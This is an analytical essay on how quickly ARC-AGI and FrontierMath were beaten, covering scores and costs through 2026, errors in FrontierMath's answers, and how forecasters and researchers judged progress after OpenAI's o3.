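The contest for small, open systems finished later. In 2025 the winning team scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. ARC Prize thought that closing the gap in accuracy was mainly an engineering problem, but that efficiency still needed new ideas. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all the winning programs are open source and run offline, and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls this the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

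At the start of 2024, Mike Knoop expected the grand prize to take at least three or four years. It took just under three, on a harder benchmark than the one he was talking about. His belief that small programs could do well on these puzzles also has some support. One of the 2025 prize papers described a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 53% and 2.9% for the released version of o3. But the small network only solved such puzzles, while o3 was a general model.

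ARC Prize doubts that the high scores measure only the ability it meant to test. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the benchmark does. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit the format by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with software and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, few of the hidden test puzzles would be very different from those the model had practised on.

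The colour code shows that the model had learned from ARC-AGI material, but not how much this raised its score. ARC Prize said it could not tell whether developers had exposed the model to this material on purpose. It also reported that, as of March 2026, the newest models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, so exposure to the public puzzles was evidently not enough for them to do well.

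### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory

ARC Prize changed the format completely in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, which consists of short games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the level score is

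min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 1% for the level. It gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish, and later levels count for more. At launch, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%.

The next model, GPT-5.5, also scored below 1%, with 0.43% in May according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 then scored about 20 times as much, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official test still understated what GPT-5.6 could do. One setting let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the other condensed long histories to fit its input.

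ARC Prize now reports results from two kinds of test. In its standard test, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the developer's own software preserves the model's hidden reasoning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test and 99.9% with the developer's software.

How long Astra reasoned affected its score much less once the model could retain its earlier reasoning. In the standard test, it scored 17.5% at the low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the developer's software, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. In the standard test, the maximum setting also cost less than the low one, about $26,000 in total compared with about $38,000.

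Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI. It thought a model that could finish a game might still need many more actions than a person. But with the developer's software at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% under similar conditions. In the offline contest, where teams can't use such large models, the best score was 72.56%.

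### FrontierMath and its wrong answers

In October 2025 Epoch asked how much of FrontierMath models could solve if they had many chances. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the first three tiers:

| Number of runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

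Under log-linear scaling, each doubling would have added the same number of points, but here the gain shrank from 5.4 points to 1.5. Epoch also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and every attempt failed. This didn't prove that GPT-5 couldn't solve them, because a model with even odds of getting each step of a ten-step solution right needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of one success.

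Epoch then pooled 127 runs by many models, which together had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, was the only one to solve 14 of those. Epoch estimated that repeating the runs indefinitely would raise the total to no more than 70%. Allowing for errors in up to 10% of the problems, it concluded that the models probably could not solve about 20%.

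The revision of June 2026 undermines that conclusion, because wrong official answers probably caused much of what looked like a limit on the models. Epoch had badly underestimated the errors, and it corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers. If all 128 had wrong official answers, the highest possible score on the old version was about 57%, the same share that the models had already solved between them. Some of the faults were probably minor. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, as Epoch's review suggested in May, the highest possible score was about 67%.

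In April 2026, before the revision, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a score of 52.4% on the first three tiers for the Pro version of that model, which seemed to leave nearly half of those problems unsolved. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers of the revised benchmark and 88% on Tier 4, which was meant to be much harder.

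Wrong answers don't explain all of the rise. GPT-5.5 went from 35% on the old Tier 4 to about 75% on the new one. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in that tier and removed 7, which leaves 31 that it did not change. If GPT-5.5 could get credit only on those 31, its old score corresponds to

35.4% × 50 ÷ 31 ≈ 57%

Something else must account for the other 18 points or so. The two scores come from different testers, and Epoch ran every model at its maximum reasoning effort.

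Terence Tao had expected the hardest original problems, those in Tier 3, to resist AI for several years. Fable 5's score on Tier 3 alone isn't public, but a lower limit follows from its total. If Tier 3 still makes up a quarter of the set and Fable 5 solved everything in the other two tiers, it must have solved at least

(0.87 − 0.75) ÷ 0.25 = 48%

of Tier 3. Its Tier 4 score suggests that the true figure was much higher. This was 19 months after Tao's comment became public.

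Epoch AI has since turned to unsolved problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The questions are written in Lean, so software can check the proofs and Epoch needs no answer key.

### Expected and actual lifetimes

The table uses the ARC Prize target of 85%. FrontierMath never had a target. Apart from Knoop's forecast for the grand prize, few of the expectations included a number of years.

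| Benchmark | Expectation | First reached 85% | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Would take years (Knoop, June 2024) | December 2024, o3-preview | About 5 years, or 6 months from the prize launch |
| ARC Prize grand prize (June 2024) | At least 3 or 4 years from the start of 2024 (Knoop) | December 2026, on ARC-AGI-2 | 2.5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | o3 might score under 30% (Chollet) | April 2026, GPT-5.5 | 13 months |
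| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | AI would need many more actions than people (ARC Prize) | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's software | 5 months |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 (November 2024) | Several years for the hardest problems (Tao) | June 2026, Claude Fable 5 | 19 months |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (July 2025) | No date given | June 2026, Claude Fable 5 | 11 months |

Each version of ARC-AGI lasted a shorter time than the one before, although its designers had made it harder for the models of the day. This was partly because models had improved and partly because companies had begun to pay attention to the benchmark. During 2025 OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published ARC-AGI scores for their models, which gave them a reason to work on such puzzles. ARC-AGI-1's five years are therefore better evidence about the models before o1 than about how long a similar test would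 last now.

### Whether o3-preview was too expensive to matter

At ARC Prize's latest prices, o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 cost about $4,560 per task, for puzzles that people would solve for $5 each. The objection that o3-preview cost too much to use for such work in December 2024 was plainly right. Chollet made the same point when he announced the score, but he also expected the cost to fall dramatically within months or years.

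A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher than o3-preview for $11.64 per task, about 390 times less. The exact factor depends on the price assigned to o3-preview, which OpenAI never sold. At the $60 per million tokens that ARC Prize first used, o3-preview's larger run would have cost about $3,420 per task, 290 times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro. Some of the saving may also have come from training on similar puzzles, which would make these tasks cheaper without making reasoning cheaper in general.

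The change on ARC-AGI-2 was just as large. The released version of o3 cost $2.52 per task at its medium setting and solved almost none of the tasks. A year later, GPT-5.5 reached 85% at $1.87 per task. Anyone who dismissed o3-preview because of its price would have been right about that system for about a year, but would have underestimated what such systems could soon do cheaply.

New abilities still tend to be expensive at first. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but the run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize had paid people about $13 for each game they tried, and $5 more if they finished it.

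## Numerical forecasts and changes of view after o3

Few of the people who discussed ARC-AGI and FrontierMath in 2024 gave a probability and a deadline for what they expected. Forecasts that included both are easier to check than a vague one such as "years", which the forecaster can reinterpret afterwards. But numerical forecasts often come with conditions, and o3 met some of these and violated others.

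### Greenblatt's five probabilities

Ryan Greenblatt made five forecasts about ARC-AGI's harder public puzzles, not its hidden ones, in his June 2024 post, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. The first two are about an imaginary team of three top machine-learning engineers, who can train GPT-4o further and have $10 million of compute and a year to work. Their system must cost less than $100 per puzzle at GPT-4o's prices.

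| Forecast | Probability | Can we settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The team could beat typical crowd workers | 70% | Not strictly, but probably true |
| The team could reach 85% | 35% | No |
| Greenblatt's own method would beat crowd workers if run on a next-generation model with much better vision | 60% | Only by rerunning it |
| The same method and model would reach 85% | 30% | Only by rerunning it |
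| Next-generation models would substantially advance performance | 80% | Yes, it came true |

The last forecast is the easiest to judge. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025, about twice what Greenblatt's method had scored with GPT-4o. The forecast's word "substantially" is vague, but a doubling fits any sensible reading of it.

Judging the first forecast requires knowing how well typical crowd workers do, which nobody had measured on the harder tasks by June 2024. Greenblatt guessed about 70%. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* quoted a research paper that reported a score of 61.9%, matching the average person. The system in that paper combined program generation with a model of only 8 billion parameters, trained a little further on each puzzle. If researchers could reach the human average that way within six months,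 a well-funded team with GPT-4o could probably have passed it in a year.

o3-preview is weaker evidence than it looks. It scored 82.8% on the public tasks with 6 samples per task and 91.5% with 1,024, so it beat any plausible figure for crowd workers. At GPT-4o's prices, which were about a sixth of o1's, those runs would have cost roughly $3 and $240 per task. Greenblatt's limit of $100 would have paid for some 430 samples, and since voting usually brings most of its gains early, o3-preview could probably have reached 85% within the limit.

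But Greenblatt's forecast was for a team of three with GPT-4o and $10 million. OpenAI has not said which model it started from or what the training cost, so the 35% forecast is unresolved. The third and fourth forecasts will probably remain unresolved too, because few people had a reason to go back to sampling thousands of Python programs once reasoning models could solve these puzzles from a one-line prompt.

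### Bets on the ARC Prize

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. On 16 December 2024, four days before OpenAI announced o3, traders put the chance that someone would claim the ARC-AGI grand prize by the end of 2025 at 49%. One trader who expected success described their reasoning as mostly "vibes" and said that the puzzles looked easy, AI companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and beating the benchmark brought status.

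o3-preview passed 85% that same week, and the bet still failed. The prize required a small program that could run offline. By late October 2025 the price on Manifold had fallen to 12%, and ARC Prize confirmed after the 2025 contest that nobody had won. A trader who had foreseen the capability exactly would have lost money by overlooking the rules.

Greenblatt set up a Manifold market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, that dropped the offline rule and allowed commercial models but kept a spending limit of roughly $10,000. He resolved the earliest date, 1 January 2025, as "no" because the cheaper o3 run had fallen about 2 points short and the cost of the run that passed 85% had far exceeded the limit. One trader complained of having bought before reading the full rules.

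By mid-2025 traders gave a 91% chance that it would happen before 2026. It probably did happen, with GPT-5.2 Pro, three weeks before the deadline. At $11.64 per task, 500 tasks would cost about $5,800.

### A survey that was open when OpenAI announced o3

The best record of what people expected on FrontierMath is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, some before the o3 announcement and some after.

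Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts with what happened. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how many of these ranges contained it.

| Question | Best when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
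| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, expert solution = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this was largely luck. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The two groups' medians were therefore roughly 10% and 50%, and the combined median was 40%. If AI Digest had closed the survey on 19 December, the FrontierMath forecast would have had the largest error of any benchmark in the survey.

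Before o3, a typical respondent thought the best score would rise from 2% to about 10% in a year, and o3 scored more than twice that within weeks. The respondents were not inclined to doubt AI. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X followers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Researchers who expected slower progress may well have been more surprised, though the survey can't show that.

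Even the size of o3's score needed interpreting. The organisers recorded it as 24%, not the 25.2% that OpenAI had reported, because they counted a score only if the AI cost no more than people who could do equally well. OpenAI had not published its costs. In a discussion on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, guessed that o3 had needed $7 per problem to score 8% and $1,200 to score 25%. For people, he guessed $200 and $1,000. If costs grow by a steady factor between those scores, and t is the fraction of the way from 8% to 25%, the two costs are equal when

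7 × (1,200 ÷ 7)ᵗ = 200 × (1,000 ÷ 200)ᵗ

This gives t ≈ 0.95, which corresponds to a score of about 24%. His earlier guesses, which put o3's cost at up to $10,000 per problem, had given 16%.

### Too low, then too high, then too low again

Manifold ran a matching market on the best FrontierMath score of 2025. Its highest option, "30% to 100%", had seemed high enough, but by mid-January traders gave it an 89% chance. The market now provided little information, so Manifold opened a new one with more options at the top.

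In the new market, traders repeated the survey's second mistake. In February 2025, Manifold showed a 59% chance of a score of 50% or more, and only a 12% chance of a score between 40% and 45%, which was the correct range. In July, traders in Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* expected a score of 55% on average. But by late October they thought it more likely than not that the best score would stay below 35%, and Manifold showed only a 9% chance for the correct range.

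Their pessimism in October was reasonable, because the best single run that Epoch AI had recorded by then scored 29%, and only ten weeks of the year were left. A much smaller group did better. The 22 forecasters in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* ended on 42.4%, though it isn't clear when they settled on that number.

Forecasters expected too much after o3, and so did the person who wrote Epoch's analysis. In May 2025 the writer expected the best score to pass 50% clearly by December, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast, since a model that could do most of the graduate-level problems would score about that. The writer now thinks that the difficulty tiers were a poor guide to what models could solve, and that one sudden jump had too much influence. Forecasters also started too high. They began from OpenAI's own figure of about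 25%, but Epoch's tests determined the result, and no version of o3 scored above 18.7% in them.

The bets on very high scores had a different flaw, because errors that Epoch later found in the problems meant no model could have scored 80% on the version of FrontierMath in use in 2025. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which drew 293 forecasters, and Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* both resolved to no. Some of the people who correctly bet against a high score may therefore have been right for the wrong reason.

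Forecasters had considered errors in the benchmark's problems, but they used Epoch's early estimates. A trader in Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* assumed that 5% of the problems were faulty and calculated that a model would need to solve about 90% of the rest. On 16 December 2024, the market gave a 29% chance of this happening by the deadline. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026, six months before the deadline, so the outcome that traders thought unlikely seems to have happened, provided that the corrected problems count as the same benchmark.

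### What one early result says about a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can check that with one event. A single outcome can still favour one person's view over another's. Suppose that Ann gave an event a 10% chance and Ben gave it 40%, and that you trusted them equally. If the event happens, then

new odds = old odds × (0.40 ÷ 0.10)

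and you should now favour Ben's view of the matter by four to one. Ann may still be perfectly calibrated, since one in ten of her 10% events ought to happen.

An early result can also reveal only which forecasts were too low. When o3 scored 25% in December 2024, everyone who had forecast a lower best score for the end of 2025 was already wrong. Forecasts of 75% were too high, but nobody could know that for another year, so anyone who ranked forecasters in January 2025 would have seen only the low forecasters' errors.

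Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch had given a median forecast of 25% for the end of 2025, with an 80% range of 14% to 60%, and he said that o3 had arrived about a year early (thezvi quotes the post). The final figure was 40.7%, above his median but well within his range, so his forecast for the end of 2025 was fairly good.

The survey's last column needs similar care. On FrontierMath, 132 people gave usable ranges and 76.5% of the ranges held, close to the 80% they were aiming for. These are not 132 separate tests, because all the ranges were about one number. Had the best model scored 55%, many of them would have failed together. Nor does the survey reveal much about any one person. It had seven questions that asked for a range, and even if their outcomes were unrelated, the standard error of a well-calibrated person's success rate would be

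√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 7) ≈ 15 percentage points

### People who changed their minds because of the scores

On the day of the announcement, Chollet wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3", in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced. He based this on o3's scores, which he contrasted with the GPT models' slow progress on his benchmark. He later gave a shorter timeline to AGI as well. The December statement includes no date for AGI, so we can't use it to judge how much of that later change was due to o3.

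Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, admitted more directly that he had been wrong. He chaired the first *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK government published on 29 January 2025. The writing had finished in December, so he added a note about o3. Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal* (2025) quotes him as writing that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". Nobody had asked Bengio for a probability beforehand, but he had no obvious reason to claim a mistake he hadn't made.

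Some people outside the field changed their minds because Chollet had changed his. On 21 December a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called the ARC-AGI result "a huge update" in the thread under *o3* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). The commenter had found Chollet's case against language models convincing mainly because Chollet had an unbeaten benchmark to support it. The commenter had half expected him to dismiss the way o3 got its score, and it mattered a good deal that he called it a breakthrough instead.

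Nat McAleese of OpenAI was struck by a different score, o3's estimated Codeforces rating of above 2,700, compared with 1,673 for o1 in September. He had thought this milestone was further away. His colleague Noam Brown thought people were reading too much into ARC-AGI. He wrote that AI researchers had often said a benchmark would take superintelligence to beat, and then been underwhelmed by the model that beat it. Brown was more excited about FrontierMath. The economist Robin Hanson similarly said of AGI that people had already seen dozens of tests on which machines caught up with humans, and might see dozens more.

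Mike Bober-Irizar, in a thread that thezvi quotes, pointed out that language models do much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles with large grids, while size makes little difference to people. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their rules, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. He thought o3 might be the first model that could read grids of the usual size reliably. If so, part of the sudden rise in scores came from that ability, and earlier models may have been better at finding the rules than their scores suggested. o3 would then be a smaller advance in reasoning than it seemed, and the earlier scores would be poor evidence that language models couldn't reason.

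### Marcus and the demonstration

Gary Marcus did not change his mind. In a post of 21 December, he called the best results "truly impressive" but objected that OpenAI had chosen what to show. Apart from ARC Prize's test, no outsider had tried o3, and everything in the presentation was maths, programming or grid puzzles. He had seen no evidence that the model could deal with open-ended problems, for which a developer can't generate practice material in advance. He also recalled earlier OpenAI demonstrations that had not led to anything the public could try, including a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019.

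Marcus was right to wait for outside tests. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April scored much lower on both benchmarks, and nobody could have learned that from the December figures. His argument that OpenAI would have called the model GPT-5 if it worked well on most kinds of problem was weaker, because a company can have many reasons for choosing a name.

His point about cost held for about a year. He wrote that o3 might cost 1,000 times as much as an ordinary person, and that even a thousandfold fall in price would not make it as good as top science graduates. By December 2025, the price of a similar ARC-AGI-1 score had fallen by a factor of about 300 to 400. He was right that a demonstration could not show whether o3 was reliable, but it could show whether any system could do these tasks at all. Six weeks earlier, no model had solved more than 2% of FrontierMath.

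### Three months from o1 to o3

Others were surprised by the speed of progress. Jason Wei of OpenAI wrote that the three-month gap between o1 and o3 mattered more than o3's performance. He said the older approach of training ever larger models had produced a new one every year or two. Brown saw "every reason to believe" that the trajectory would continue. Both worked for the company selling the models, but they also knew more than outsiders about what was coming next.

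Lambert cited both the speed and the scores as reasons for changing his view. He called o3 a step change as influential as the release of GPT-4, and "far more unexpected than o1", because rumours had prepared people for o1 for months. He thought even people who believed those rumours would not have predicted o3, though he believed it used the same method as o1 on a larger scale. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the post had been a process of convincing himself to train a reasoning model in 2025.

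The gap between o1 and o3 was longer than their announcement dates suggested. The researcher known as Davidad pointed out that OpenAI had tested o1 for safety before announcing it, but announced o3 before its safety testing began. The blogger thezvi estimated the gap at four to five months when measured from the same stage of development. He also noted that part of the improvement came from spending over $1,000 on a task, which a company can't repeat many times. He expected the next jump of this size to take substantially longer unless o3 sped up the research.

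His view mostly held up on these benchmarks over the following year. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 25% in the six weeks after the benchmark's launch in November 2024, but reached only 41% by the end of 2025. On ARC-AGI-1, no public model matched o3-preview until GPT-5.2 Pro a year later. Wei was right that the new approach would keep working, but anyone who extrapolated from the gains between o1 and o3 would have expected far too much from 2025.

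### The method, and why nobody had used it sooner

Newspapers reported in autumn 2024 that AI progress was hitting a wall. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on 23 December, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, granted that larger models had been gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he thought the techniques behind o3 meant that scaling was continuing, "and if anything the curve has steepened". He argued that one now had to count the compute a model used after training as well as the compute used to train it. He took o3's scores as evidence and expected this new way of using compute to last.

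Some forum readers asked why nobody had built a model like o1 or o3 in 2022, if these were just language models trained by reinforcement learning to get checkable answers right. Reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought prompting were both well known by then, and plenty of people had suggested combining them. OpenAI may have been busy with its products, they reasoned, but Google DeepMind had the money and staff to try many odd ideas at once.

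One answer was that simple ideas in machine learning are often hard to get working. When a researcher tries one and gets a worse result, it can take weeks to tell whether the idea is bad or the code has a subtle mistake. Even an idea that works in a small experiment still needs engineers to make it stable at full scale. A company in a hurry will choose something it already knows how to do. This explanation fits Brown's account of years of research at OpenAI, much of it unsuccessful.

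The person who asked the question suspected instead that the obvious approach fails without some undisclosed trick. The simple training loop that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero is evidence against this, but DeepSeek started from a far stronger model than anyone had in 2022. The same loop might have taught GPT-3 very little, because GPT-3 would seldom have produced a right answer to reinforce. If that is the main reason for the delay, the idea was available years before models were good enough to use it, and a researcher who tried it in 2022 could reasonably have given up on it.
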